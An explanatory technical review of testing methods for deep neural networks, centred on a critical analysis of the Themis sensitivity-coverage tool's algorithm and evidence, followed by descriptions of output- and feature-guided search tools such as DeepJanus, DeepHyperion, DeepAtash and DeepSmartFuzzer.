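Neurons that never react count as converged almost at once. In the toy network, rain never changes h₁, so all of h₁'s differences are zero and there is nothing left to estimate. This avoids giving h₁ a fixed target that rain can never meet. But 100% coverage under rain doesn't show how h₁ behaves in a shadow, which does change it.

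The MCSE measures how precisely the walk has estimated the mean, so a neuron can pass even if its differences are far from normally distributed. Huang and colleagues argue that the signed differences usually follow a normal distribution, and they use this to support a claim about finding nearly all faults. However, their algorithm stores absolute differences, which can't be negative. If the signed differences formed a bell curve centered on zero, the absolute differences would have the shape of only its right half.

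### Changing the noise by gradient ascent

The paper contradicts itself about which neurons go on to Phase 3. The overview first describes passing on the converged neurons, then raising the sensitivity of the unconverged ones, but lists the same six neurons both times. The algorithm uses the unconverged neurons, which makes more sense because Themis still needs to test them.

For each image, the search adds up the sensitivity of these neurons and changes θ to increase the total. It uses gradient ascent, which moves θ in the direction that raises S:

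θ′ = θ + η × dS/dθ

Here η is the step size. Suppose that for some image S(θ) = 3θ², with θ = 0.2 and η = 0.1. The gradient is 6θ = 1.2, so θ becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.32. Sensitivity rises from 0.12 to about 0.31. A second step would take θ to 0.512 and S to about 0.79.

If the allowed range ended at 0.5, that second step would take θ outside it. The printed algorithm doesn't show a check for this, so an implementation should move θ back to the limit. Themis starts from random values of θ, which helps because the gradient in this example is zero at θ = 0, and a search that started there would never move.

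Suppose only h₂ in the toy network has not converged. Its sensitivity is 2θ until the rain reaches 0.10, so the gradient is 2. Starting from θ = 0.05 with a step size of 0.01, the search moves to 0.07 and then to 0.09, where the car turns right. The developer does not have to specify that h₂ should fall, or how far, but the search still depends on the cap on rain, which has to be above 0.075.

Gradient ascent also requires a noise model whose output changes smoothly with θ. The fog formula works, but DeepRoad's snow generator would not, because it has no θ to adjust. For random pixel noise, the program should draw one pattern for each image and let θ scale it. If it drew a new pattern each time, a rise in sensitivity might come from the new pattern rather than from θ.

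An implementation of Phase 3 should change θ, as the text describes. The printed line for this phase starts from the whole perturbed image, so readers could think the search changes individual pixels. Changing each pixel freely would produce adversarial noise, which might look nothing like rain.

From the second round on, each neuron's list contains differences caused by random noise and differences caused by noise that the search selected for being disruptive, and Themis fits a single bell curve to all of them.

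### Sampling neurons to save time

Running MCMC for every neuron is slow. ResNet56, one of the networks tested, has 532,490 neurons, so Themis fits distributions for only about 1,000 of them.

Themis chooses the sample by calculating the variance of each neuron's differences, sorting the neurons by variance, and picking them at even intervals down the list. For ResNet56, it picks every 532nd neuron. In a network with six neurons whose variances are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.30, a sample of three might contain those with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30. Neurons with a larger variance take longer to converge, so the sample includes slow and fast ones in about the same proportions as the whole network.

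A plain random sample would also work quite well. With 1,000 neurons, it would usually estimate the converged share to within about three percentage points. Sorting first makes the estimate steadier and takes little extra work. Huang and colleagues found that 1,000 neurons gave the same coverage as measuring all of them, and that larger samples added little.

The sampler made testing 8 to 75 times faster on their ten networks. The table shows five of them, with total testing times in seconds:

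| Network | Neurons | With sampler | Without sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 (driving) | 1,560 | 202 | 2,055 |
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 7,206 | 160 | 11,171 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 14,888 | 202 | 10,273 |
| ResNet56 (CIFAR-10) | 532,490 | 241 | 18,036 |
| DenseNet121 (CIFAR-10) | 563,210 | 155 | 1,613 |

The number of rounds was almost the same with and without the sampler, for example 24 and 25 for DAVE-2. This suggests that the sample estimates coverage well enough to stop the search at about the right time.

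The number of neurons doesn't fully explain some of the testing times. For DAVE-2, the sampler reduces the number of neurons by only about a third, from 1,560 to 1,000, yet testing became ten times faster. Without the sampler, LeNet-1 took seven times as long as DenseNet121, even though DenseNet121 has 78 times as many neurons and both finished in five or six rounds. Something else must have differed between these runs, so the speed-ups are a poor guide to how much time the sampler would save on another network.

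Even with the sampler, Phase 3 accounts for most of the reported time, including 178 of the 241 seconds for ResNet56. Huang and colleagues attribute this to repeated MCMC, which the algorithm places in Phase 2, so the timings don't match the phases exactly. On a machine with four graphics cards, Themis took 27.1% longer on average than the four earlier tools in the comparison. (The paper's discussion of limitations puts the extra time at 20%.)

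### What the user still supplies

To run Themis, a developer has to provide:

- clean inputs, preferably ones that the network gets right, because the algorithm never looks at labels
- the noise model E(θ) and the allowed range of θ
- the stopping settings, which are the desired coverage c, the error threshold t and the sample size k
- the details of the two numerical methods, including the step size for the ascent, for which the paper gives no value, and the length of the MCMC walk

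For a steering angle, the developer also has to add a tolerance, because the algorithm as written counts any change in the angle as a fault.

The developer must also decide what counts as a neuron. Huang and colleagues list 107,786 neurons for LeNet-5 in *Themis*, while the NSS paper lists 44,426 for a network with the same name. This choice affects the sensitivity total and the pool the sampler draws from.

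Adding a time limit to Themis would also be wise, because its algorithm stops only when it reaches a coverage threshold. Guo and colleagues describe the usual coverage-guided loop as also stopping when the computing budget runs out.

None of these settings specifies a value that an activation should reach, so Themis does remove preset activation targets. However, it applies the same error threshold to every neuron, whatever the neuron's scale. A neuron whose activations vary by hundredths therefore converges almost immediately, while one whose activations vary by tens can keep the search running for a long time. The sensitivity total is also biased towards neurons with large activations. Dividing each neuron's differences by its usual range would reduce both effects, but would require measuring that range first.

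### Other uses of sensitivity

DeepSensor, an earlier method, also measures how neurons respond to small changes. In *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) add slight noise to an image and measure how the network's loss changes. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They then divide responsibility for the change among the neurons using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a participant's contribution over every group it could join. To remove a neuron from a group, they set its activation to zero.

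Jin and colleagues call a neuron "excitable" if its Shapley value is above a threshold, 0.5 in their experiments. DeepSensor looks for inputs that activate as many excitable neurons as possible. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which candidate inputs share information about the best results so far. This search needs no gradients, so it could also handle noise that doesn't change smoothly.

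Unlike Themis, DeepSensor needs correct labels and a preset threshold, but its loss can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Brightening the toy road image and adding rain both gave a sensitivity of 0.60. If "left" is correct, however, the loss falls when the image is brightened and rises when rain is added.

Huang and colleagues implemented Themis in PyTorch and report that MindSpore's security library now includes it. The public MindSpore code differs so much from the paper that it is a different method.

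MindSpore measures coverage on up to 100 of the most reactive neurons in each layer. For each neuron it runs a random walk of 1,000 steps, and by default it treats the neuron as converged if the walk accepts more than half of the proposed moves. The walk always explores the same bell curve, and the neuron's measured differences determine only where the walk starts and how large its steps are. Neurons that react weakly get smaller steps, which are accepted more often, so these neurons pass. With 32 images, a neuron passes if its average difference is below roughly 0.8. Milder noise therefore tends to produce higher coverage, even though the search is meant to find sensitive neurons.

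In each round, MindSpore's SensitivityMaximizingFuzzer, found in the *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing* source code, applies one randomly chosen mutation to every seed. It keeps the batch with the highest coverage, then starts the next round from the original seeds. Coverage affects when the run stops and which batch the final report evaluates, but not the next mutation. Despite its name, the fuzzer contains no gradient ascent on sensitivity, so a developer who wants the search described in the paper would have to write Phase 3 separately.

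## How far the evidence for Themis goes

Huang and colleagues claim that Themis finds 3.78 times as many faults as four earlier methods. They also claim that once its coverage reaches 100%, there is a 95% probability that Themis has explored every kind of internal behaviour that leads to a fault. The objections below without citations are inferences from the paper's numbers and formulas, not published findings.

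### The comparison with earlier tools

The experiments cover ten networks and six datasets. Three of the networks recognize handwritten digits, four classify photographs, two detect malware and one steers a car. Huang and colleagues applied four kinds of noise to each network at five strengths, and had each method generate inputs until its own coverage measure reached 100%.

| Method | Main setting | Average number of test inputs |
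|---|---|---|
| Themis | 1,000 sampled neurons | 21,399 |
| DeepXplore's neuron coverage | Threshold 0.5 | 3,774 |
| DeepGauge's k-multisection coverage | k = 1,000 | 18,501 |
| DeepImportance | 12 important neurons | 20,052 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | Upper limit 2,000 | 26,757 |

Themis ran 5.7 times as many inputs as DeepXplore, so it would have found several times as many faults even if its inputs were no better than DeepXplore's. But it ran fewer inputs than surprise adequacy and still found more faults. The four earlier methods averaged 17,271 inputs, and Themis found roughly three times as many faults per input as they did, so the size of the test sets can't explain the whole result.

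Some of the faults may be repeats, because Themis gives every image a new noise strength in each round and records a fault each time the answer changes. Its runs lasted 4 to 32 rounds. If rain of strength 0.08 turns the toy car the wrong way in one round and rain of strength 0.10 does so in the next, Themis records two faults from one image.

Themis also does well on time per failure, one of the measures in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026). It took 27.1% longer than the earlier methods on average, but this works out to about a third of their time per fault.

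The most serious gap in the comparison is the lack of an unguided baseline, such as applying the strongest allowed noise to every image. In the toy network, this baseline finds the fault at the first attempt, because the maximum rain of 0.10 is above the 0.075 at which the steering flips. Themis raises the noise wherever that changes the activations more, so it will often end up at the maximum too. Without the baseline, nobody can tell how many of the extra faults come from measuring sensitivity and how many from stronger noise.

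The paper also leaves unclear what Themis could change in the experiments. It searches by adjusting the noise strength, but the experiments fix the strength at five values. If those values were upper limits, Themis could raise the strength towards them, while the other methods might have stayed well below.

### Adversarial attacks in place of rain

Huang and colleagues cite raindrops and fog to motivate Themis, but they tested neither. They used Gaussian noise and three adversarial attacks: Carlini-Wagner, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. These attacks are designed to find changes that make the network fail, so they, rather than Themis, account for much of the search.

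Huang and colleagues defend their choice of the four perturbations by noting that earlier papers used them, and they describe all four as common in real applications. Gaussian noise does resemble camera sensor noise, but adversarial perturbations occur only when someone computes them.

The strongest attacks also allow very large changes. For two of them, the limit on how much any pixel could change ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a limit of 0.5 lets an attack turn any image entirely mid-grey. A uniformly grey image has no correct label, but Themis would still record a fault if the network's prediction changed. Harel-Canada and colleagues used limits no higher than 0.3 in their study of neuron coverage.

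The malware results raise a different problem, because Gaussian noise might produce inputs that no real app could have. The network's input for a permission is 1 if an Android app requests it and 0 if it doesn't, but noise might turn the 1 into 0.97. DeepXplore avoided this by only adding entries to an app's manifest.

The Gaussian results on images are therefore the closest to ordinary conditions. Themis did at least as well with Gaussian noise as under attack. Its correlations over all ten networks averaged 0.83 with the noise and between 0.76 and 0.80 with the three attacks.

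### Why random testing would score almost 1

These correlations are Huang and colleagues' main evidence. For each network and kind of noise, they measured the network's error rate at each of the five noise strengths and counted the faults each method found before its coverage reached 100%. They then correlated the five error rates with each method's five fault counts, and called the method's fault detection strong if the correlation was above 0.7.

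Themis scored between 0.70 and 0.95 in all 40 cases. The earlier methods scored between −0.89 and 0.79, and only 11 of their 160 results were above 0.7.

Themis's strong results on this measure do not show that it searches well, because a tester that does no searching can score higher. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 noisy images at random at each of five noise strengths, and the error rates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The tester will find about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 faults. The correlation between error rate and faults found is then almost exactly 1, which is higher than any of Themis's results.

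A perfect search would do worse, because if it turned all 1,000 images into faults at every strength, the fault count would be constant and the correlation would be undefined.

The earlier methods may have scored low because they stopped once they reached full coverage. Suppose that under weak noise the error rate is 10% and a method needs 3,000 inputs to reach full coverage, so it finds 300 faults. Strong noise raises the error rate to 50% but also spreads the activations more widely, so the method reaches full coverage after 500 inputs and finds only 250 faults. The correlation between error rate and faults found is then negative, even though the method was right about every input it tried.

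Huang and colleagues explain that Themis tends to generate more tests for less accurate networks, because those networks have more variable activations, and that more tests can expose more faults. By their account, the high correlation therefore depends partly on the number of tests.

The threshold of 0.7 comes from Harel-Canada and colleagues, who took it from a general scale for describing correlations. They used it to test whether neuron coverage correlates with attack success, which is a different quantity. Correlating a fault count with an error rate is less informative, because both measure how often the network goes wrong.

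Harel-Canada and colleagues also discounted any correlation with a p-value above 0.05. Huang and colleagues give no p-values, but with only five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to meet that threshold, and four of Themis's 40 results do. Together, the 40 results are still far too consistent to be due to chance. Themis clearly finds more faults when networks make more errors, as random testing would too.

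None of the 200 correlations in the table of results lies between 0.41 and 0.69, although 16 lie between −0.69 and −0.41. Correlations based on five points usually scatter widely, so a gap just below the 0.7 threshold is surprising. The paper doesn't explain the gap or tabulate the fault counts behind each correlation, so a reader can't check it. The introduction also gives the earlier methods' highest correlation as 0.59, which isn't in the table.

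### Did the earlier tools reach 100%?

The comparison also assumes that the earlier methods reached full coverage, which is hard to believe for at least two of them.

Two of the CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet56 and DenseNet121, also appear in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study. There, with the same threshold of 0.5, sets of 100 images covered 5.42% and 1.20% of the neurons. Even attacks designed to raise coverage reached no more than about 6.6% and 1.4%. More images would cover more neurons, but DeepXplore supposedly reached 100% with an average of 3,774. Harel-Canada and colleagues scaled the activations in each layer, and skipping that step would make the threshold easier to pass, though not for neurons that never activate.

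DeepImportance has a harder limit, because each test reaches only one combination of clusters. Twelve neurons with three clusters each give 531,441 combinations, which is 26 times the average number of tests in the experiment. Full coverage would have been possible only if most neurons had just two clusters.

The tools may have used definitions that differ from those in the original papers, or they may have stopped for another reason. Either would affect how many inputs each tool ran, and therefore how many faults it could find.

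The paper's neuron counts contain another apparent mistake. The two malware detectors are named <200,200> and <200,10>, which suggests a few hundred neurons each, but the paper lists 35,410 and 15,230. Harel-Canada and colleagues list exactly those numbers for two networks that recognize handwritten digits. A copying error like this wouldn't change the fault counts, but it suggests that the other figures need checking.

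### What retraining added

Huang and colleagues also retrained each network on the faults each method found. According to the paper's introduction, accuracy rose by 0.21% to 8.77% with Themis and by 0.01% to 3.48% with the earlier methods. A later passage gives Themis's largest gain as 11.56%, for DenseNet121 under projected gradient descent, but they don't explain why this exceeds the maximum in the introduction.

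Themis's reported gains were, on average, 14.7 times those of earlier methods. The largest gain in the introduction is only 2.5 times the earlier methods' largest, so cases where an earlier method gained almost nothing probably raised the average a lot. For example, a gain of 0.21% is 21 times a gain of 0.01%, but neither would matter much to a developer.

Themis also supplied more examples to learn from, which Huang and colleagues give as the main reason for its larger gains. Retraining on equal numbers of faults from each method would show whether Themis's faults are also more useful.

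Huang and colleagues don't say whether the images used to measure accuracy were separate from those used for retraining. If they overlapped, part of the gain could be memorisation. The accuracy also seems to have been measured under the same kind of noise, since they describe it as "regained". A network retrained on one attack usually resists that attack better, so this result is little evidence of how the retrained network would cope with rain.

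### The claim to find nearly all faults

The claim of full coverage is more ambitious than the claim that Themis beats four other tools. If the coverage claim were true, a developer could stop testing at 100% coverage and expect few unexpected faults from that kind of noise.

Huang and colleagues argue for Themis in three steps, each reasonable up to a point. They start from the idea that faults come with large changes in activation. They then argue that each neuron's changes follow a normal distribution. They conclude that once Themis has identified that distribution, it has covered the full range of changes, including the large ones that cause faults.

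### Large changes and wrong answers

A fault always requires a certain amount of sensitivity, because a network's answer can't change unless its output changes. The toy network's logit is 0.30 on the clean image, so rain has to lower it by at least 0.30 to turn the car.

Images differ in how much their output must change before the answer flips. If an image's output is only 0.1 from the decision boundary, a change of 0.2 can flip the answer. If another image's output is 5 from the boundary, a change of 4 leaves the answer the same, so that image has no fault even though it is twenty times as sensitive.

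This matters less for the search than for coverage, because Themis compares each noisy image only with its own clean version, whose distance from the boundary is fixed. Coverage pools the changes from all the images. A change of 0.2 falls in the middle of that pool, so coverage doesn't identify it as a fault.

Summing over all neurons also obscures changes in the few that determine the model's output. If each of ResNet56's 532,490 neurons changes by 0.001, the total is over 500, even though the logits may barely change.

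Huang and colleagues report that faults became more common as sensitivity rose. But stronger noise increases both, so they would rise together even if sensitivity couldn't identify which images fail. *Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2024), a journal paper on selecting test images by sensitivity, provides better support. It isn't independent evidence, though, because three of the four people who developed Themis also worked on it.

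### Whether the changes form a bell curve

To support the normal distribution, Huang and colleagues cite work that treats a neural network as a differential equation, and other work on how random noise spreads through such equations.

A simpler argument supports the assumption of normality. If Gaussian noise is slight enough, a neuron's activation changes in proportion to the change in each pixel. The total change in activation is then a weighted sum of normally distributed numbers, which is itself normally distributed. The assumption may therefore be quite accurate for a single image and very mild noise.

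The bell-curve assumption fails when the changes from many images are combined. Suppose a neuron's changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 on half the images and 1 on the other half. The combined standard deviation is 0.71. In a bell curve, about 0.27% of the changes would be more than three standard deviations from the mean, but here about 1.7% are, six times as many. If faults occur with the largest changes, the fitted curve is least accurate for the changes that matter most for finding faults.

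Many neurons also don't change. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on both the clean and the noisy image has a difference of exactly zero, and a large number of exact zeros doesn't fit a bell curve. The argument also requires random noise, but the changes in an adversarial attack are chosen deliberately.

The algorithm then makes the fit worse by storing absolute differences. Suppose the signed differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their absolute values have a mean of about 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.60. A normal curve with those values puts 9% of its weight below zero, where no absolute value can be. It also puts only about 0.013% of its weight above 3, when the true figure is 0.27%, so it underestimates the frequency of changes that large by a factor of about 20.

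As confirmation that the differences are normally distributed, Huang and colleagues show that the fitted means varied by less than 10% between sets of test inputs. But the means can be stable without the distribution being normal. The average of a thousand die rolls, for example, is almost always close to 3.5, even though the rolls don't form a bell curve. Plotting the differences for a few dozen neurons would have been a more direct test.

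### What the standard error measures

Themis stops when enough neurons have a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.0. This rule is somewhat reasonable because a network that reacts erratically to noise gets more testing.

Themis calculates the error with ArviZ, a Python package for analysing statistical models. ArviZ's source code uses the formula given earlier, so the error measures how precisely a mean has been estimated, not how much of the allowed noise the tests have tried.

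Tests can estimate a mean precisely long before they trigger a rare fault. By the estimate given earlier, a neuron whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 passes after about 40 tests. Suppose every neuron is like this and one random test in 100 triggers a fault. Coverage would reach 100% after about 40 tests, but the chance that none of them triggered a fault would be 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%.

The cut-off also depends on how the software rounds numbers. ArviZ's summary function rounds this error to three decimal places by default, and the estimate of 40 tests is based on that default. The package's documentation gives the default as two decimals, although the example on the same page shows three. With two decimals, 0.0 would mean anything below 0.005, and a neuron with a standard deviation of 1 would pass after about 40 tests instead of 4,000. Huang and colleagues don't state which version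 of ArviZ they used, so anyone who repeats the experiment should set the number of decimals explicitly.

The 95% figure comes from the confidence level Themis uses when it fits each neuron's distribution. At best, it describes how often a fit is right, not the chance that Themis has found every fault. Even if each of the 1,000 sampled neurons had a 95% chance of a correct fit, 50 fits would be wrong on average.

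The search also changes the distribution that Themis estimates. Suppose rain in the toy network is equally likely to have any density up to 0.10, so the average change in h₂ is 0.10. After the first round, gradient ascent pushes the rain towards its limit, where the change is 0.20. One random round and one round at the limit give an average of 0.15, while one random round and three at the limit give 0.175. The fitted mean therefore depends on how long the search has run, and it matches neither the average change for ordinary rain (0.10) nor the change for the worst rain (0.20).

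Huang and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that the samples can by chance form a normal distribution that differs from the true one, and that there is "a significant probability" of missing a small share of the behaviour that causes faults. They also don't claim that retraining will remove the faults Themis finds.

Testing the coverage claim directly would take fairly little compute. A tester could choose a noise model with one parameter, such as fog density, and run 1,000 images at 100 evenly spaced strengths. These 100,000 runs would locate nearly every fault for those images. The tester could then run Themis until it reported 100% coverage and count how many of the images with faults Themis had found.

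### Independent checks

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Themis in 2025 or 2026. The review by Guo and colleagues, which covers work up to April 2025, cites the Themis paper and calls for more standardised evaluation across the field. Kim and colleagues did independently check Neural Coverage in detail in January 2026, testing its formula and the experiments behind it, and released their code and data.

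A similar check of Themis would have to start from the paper's algorithm, because the version in MindSpore doesn't use the standard error to calculate coverage.

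## Searching by outputs, input features and simulated events

Coverage-guided fuzzers and Themis both use the activations inside a network to guide their search. Other searches use the network's output, visible properties of the input such as the boldness of a handwritten digit, or what happens to a car in a simulator. Most of these need no access to the network's internals, so a tester can use them on a product whose supplier keeps the network secret. But the developer usually has to supply a score, and often a list of features or a model of the input.

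### One generation of an evolutionary search

Many of these tools use evolutionary search, which works on a set of candidate inputs called the population. A fitness function scores each candidate, and here a lower score means the network is closer to failing. In each round, or generation, the search keeps the best candidates and makes new ones by combining pairs of them (crossover) and changing the results slightly (mutation). Some searches also copy the best inputs they find into an archive, so they aren't lost in later generations.

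In the toy steering network, suppose the developer allows rain θ of up to 0.05 and a shadow that darkens the left half by an amount s of up to 0.06. The logit is z = 0.30 − 4θ − 3s. It can serve as the fitness score, because the car turns the wrong way once z is negative. The heaviest rain alone gives z = 0.10 and the darkest shadow alone gives z = 0.12, so neither causes a fault.

| Candidate | Rain θ | Shadow s | Fitness z |
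|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| D | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The search keeps A and B. Crossover takes the rain from A and the shadow from B, which gives z = 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.15 = −0.05, and the car turns right. The opposite combination scores 0.23 and would not survive the next generation.

Unlike Themis's sensitivity, this score also tells harmful changes from harmless ones, so the search would drop a brightened road image.

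For classifiers, Maryam and colleagues used a similar score when they compared generative models:

fitness(x) = confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in any other class

If a network scores an image of a 5 at 0.6 for "5" and 0.3 for "6", the fitness is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. A negative fitness means the network misclassified the image. The search used a population of 25, kept the best ten in each generation and ran for at most 250 generations. It doubled the size of the mutations whenever the best score failed to improve.

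The number of generations is a poor measure of how long a search takes. With large mutations on handwritten digits, the search needed 27 generations on average with the diffusion model and 63 with the autoencoder. But the diffusion model took about a second to draw each image, and the autoencoder about a quarter of a millisecond. If the program drew the images one at a time, drawing them would have taken 11 minutes per search with the diffusion model and under half a second with the autoencoder.

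A search like this stops at the first failure. Restarting it from similar seeds may repeatedly lead to the same weakness, so the developer learns little about where else the network goes wrong.

### DeepJanus and the frontier of behaviours

In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) try to map the whole border between inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Their tool, DeepJanus, collects pairs of similar inputs, one on each side of that border. The idea is that a failing input is more likely to be a fair test if the system handles a near-identical input correctly.

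DeepJanus moves the control points of a vector-drawn digit or the points that define the centre line of a road. In the road tests, a steering network has to keep a car in its lane in BeamNG, a driving simulator. DeepJanus rejects any road that crosses itself or leaves a fixed square.

Each input first gets a score that is positive when the system behaves correctly. For digits, this is the difference in confidence described above. For the car, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre during the drive. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays 1.5 metres from the centre scores 0.5, and one that strays 2.3 metres scores −0.3.

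DeepJanus tries to minimize the product of the two scores in a pair. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.04. If a mutation lowers the second score to −0.05, the product turns negative because the pair now straddles the border between passing and failing. The program records every such pair as −1, so pushing the failing input further into failure doesn't improve the result. If both inputs fail, with scores of −0.3 and −0.2, the product is positive again, and minimizing it favors pairs closer to the border.

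A second fitness function, which DeepJanus maximises, spreads the pairs out:

f₁ = distance to the nearest pair in the archive − k × distance between the pair's two members

For digits, k is 0.1, so a pair whose members are 2 apart and whose nearest neighbour is 5 away scores 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.8. DeepJanus compares the two fitness values separately rather than adding them, and ranks one pair above another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one.

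The archive works much like TensorFuzz's novelty test, but it measures distance between inputs instead of activations. A new pair that straddles the border enters the archive if its distance from every stored pair is above a threshold, which was 4 for digits. Otherwise, the archive compares the new pair with its nearest stored pair and keeps the one whose two members are more alike. The developer sets the threshold and so decides how finely to map the border. The tool also replaces some of the worst candidates with new ones, drawn first from seeds that have not yet produced a result.

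Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on a good and a poor version of each system. The good digit classifier classified 99.11% of test images correctly, and the poor one 84.34%. The good steering network was trained on a set that included 30 varied roads, and the poor one on a single wavy road.

For the car, they judged the roads by American highway design guidelines, which recommend a turning radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. Nearly all the roads on the good network's border broke this rule, while the poor network also failed on many roads that met it. The check is useful because a program can apply it, so nobody has to decide by eye whether a road looks realistic. However, roads that break the rule can still exist, since a car park can have tighter turns.

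The results for digits were less clear. People recognised 69 of 90 misclassified images from the good classifier's border as the original digit. The poor classifier's border overlapped more with readable digits, as expected, but even a network with 99% accuracy had a border mostly among digits people could read. Only one person judged each image, so the 69 is approximate.

DeepJanus also measures the radius of the border, which is the average distance of the border's inputs from a simple reference input, such as a straight road. If three failing roads lie 3, 5 and 7 from the straight one, the radius is 5. Because the radius is an average, it doesn't grow with the number of failures. A larger radius means the system handles more unusual inputs before it fails, and in both tasks the better system had the larger radius.

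### DeepHyperion's map of input features

A developer still can't tell from a list of pairs what the failing inputs have in common. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) arranges the inputs on a map whose axes are features that people can name, such as how bold a digit is and how far it tilts. Each cell holds only the input that makes the system behave worst, out of those the search has found with that cell's features.

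The method is MAP-Elites, an existing algorithm. It multiplies each feature value by a constant and rounds down to find an input's cell, so with a constant of 100, a boldness of 0.437 belongs in column 43. Then it picks a filled cell at random, mutates the input in it, and finds the cell where the result belongs.

Suppose a mutated digit has a fitness of 0.5 and lands in a cell whose current digit scores 0.3. The search discards the new digit because the current one is closer to failing. If the cell had been empty, the search would have kept the new digit, even with a fitness of 0.9. DeepHyperion can then mutate it further, as coverage-guided fuzzers do with inputs that trigger new activations. A very thin digit that the model classifies correctly and confidently is worth keeping because the next mutation may produce a thin digit that the model misclassifies.

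People have to choose the axes. For digits, three of the researchers labelled 30 images in a pilot and 600 more afterwards, and settled on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then looked for a formula for each that matched their ratings. The number of light pixels matched boldness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67, and a measure of the gaps between strokes matched discontinuity at 0.90. They dropped smoothness because they often disagreed about it and the best formula had a correlation of only 0.05 with their ratings.

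The rotation formula was kept although its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.43. It accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in those ratings, so a developer who sees "tilted to the left" on the map should look at a few of the images before acting on it.

DeepHyperion found far more failures than two earlier tools in the same time. The ranges in the table cover different pairs of features.

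| Tool | Digits, failures in one hour | Simulated car, failures in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion | 1,163 to 7,292 | 140 to 213 |
| DLFuzz | 111 | – |
| DeepJanus | 43 | 5 |

DeepJanus's totals are probably low because its archive rejects near-duplicates, so they don't fairly measure how often it encounters failures. Zohdinasab and colleagues also counted the cells that contained at least one failure, which ignores duplicates within a cell. For the car, DeepHyperion found failures in 53 cells with its best pair of features, and DeepJanus found them in about 5.

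This count favours DeepHyperion in another way, because the map used to score the tools is the one that guided its search. The best pair of axes for the car described how it drove, using its average distance from the centre of the lane and how much the steering varied. A car that leaves its lane tends to have a large average distance from the centre, so that axis partly measures the failure itself. The number of turns and the sharpest bend gave fewer failing cells, but they are more useful axes for a developer who wants to know what kind of road causes trouble.

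The map can also show how often inputs in a cell fail. DeepHyperion classifies a combination of features as failure-prone if more than 80% of the inputs it generated there failed and the lower end of a confidence interval is above 65%. With a 95% interval, nine failures out of ten would not qualify because the lower end is about 60%, but eighteen out of twenty would because it is about 70%. These rates apply to inputs that the search has pushed towards failure, so ordinary thin digits will fail much less often than the map shows.

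Choosing features and building a model of the input both take expert work. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents DeepTheia, a tool meant to remove that work by taking features from what a neural network has learned about the images and changing the images with a diffusion model. People found that the images in a cell belonged together, but this doesn't show that they could say what the images shared. In the same dissertation, software engineers compared several ways of explaining failures, including feature maps, and found none of the explanations useful in 28% of cases.

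### DeepAtash, where the developer picks the target

*DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) lets a developer who already knows which kind of input is causing trouble search for failures in one cell of the map. For example, a digit reader might work well in the laboratory, but its users might write thin, left-leaning digits that are rare in the training set. The developer could then search the cell that covers those digits.

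One fitness function counts the cells between a candidate and the target. If the target is a boldness of 40 to 50 and a tilt of 0 to 5, a digit with a boldness of 63 is 13 above the range, which rounds up to two cells because each cell is 10 wide along that axis. A tilt of −2 adds one more, for a distance of three. The other two functions measure how close the network is to failing and how much the candidate differs from those already in the archive.

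The tests used handwritten digits and film reviews, with DeepHyperion as the baseline because it tries to fill every cell. Each tool had ten one-hour runs per target. The paper reports that DeepAtash found up to 29 times as many failures inside the target as DeepHyperion. That matches the result for one film-review target, a chosen number of positive words and verbs, where DeepAtash averaged 32.0 failures and DeepHyperion 1.1. (Another table gives 37.6 for that target, which would make the ratio 34, apparently because two rows were swapped.) The ratio was higher on one digit target, at 6.8 failures to 0.1, and on six targets DeepHyperion found none. Averaged over all the targets, the ratio was about 12 for both digits and reviews. On one digit target DeepHyperion found more, with 2.4 failures to DeepAtash's 1.2.

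The choice of targets explains some of this. Zohdinasab and colleagues picked cells in which DeepHyperion had produced fewer inputs than average, or none, because they wanted to imitate features that are rare during development and common in use. This selection makes DeepHyperion look weaker, and the ratio would be smaller for a typical cell.

In DeepAtash, the developer sets a target by hand, which Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their objection is much weaker here, because a developer can easily learn from users that the failing digits are thin, while nobody can know beforehand that a neuron's activation should fall below 0.05. The target can also be useful without containing the fault's cause. If the search finds no failures among thin, left-leaning digits, the developer has learned something about inputs the product will receive.

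### Planning mutations with a tree search

*DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) plans a sequence of changes to an image, whereas the tools described so far choose among finished inputs. It divides the image into nine regions and treats testing as a two-player, turn-based game. The first player picks a region, and the second chooses whether to change its contrast, change its brightness or blur it. The game ends when the image differs too much from the original.

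To choose the moves it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from programs that play board games. The program builds a tree of possible moves. It follows the most promising branch, adds a new move at the end, plays on at random to complete the change, and measures the reward. It then passes the reward back up the branch, so that every move on the way gets a better or worse average. The value of a move is

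v + e × √(ln N / n)

where v is the average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position before it, and e sets how much it favours moves it has seldom tried.

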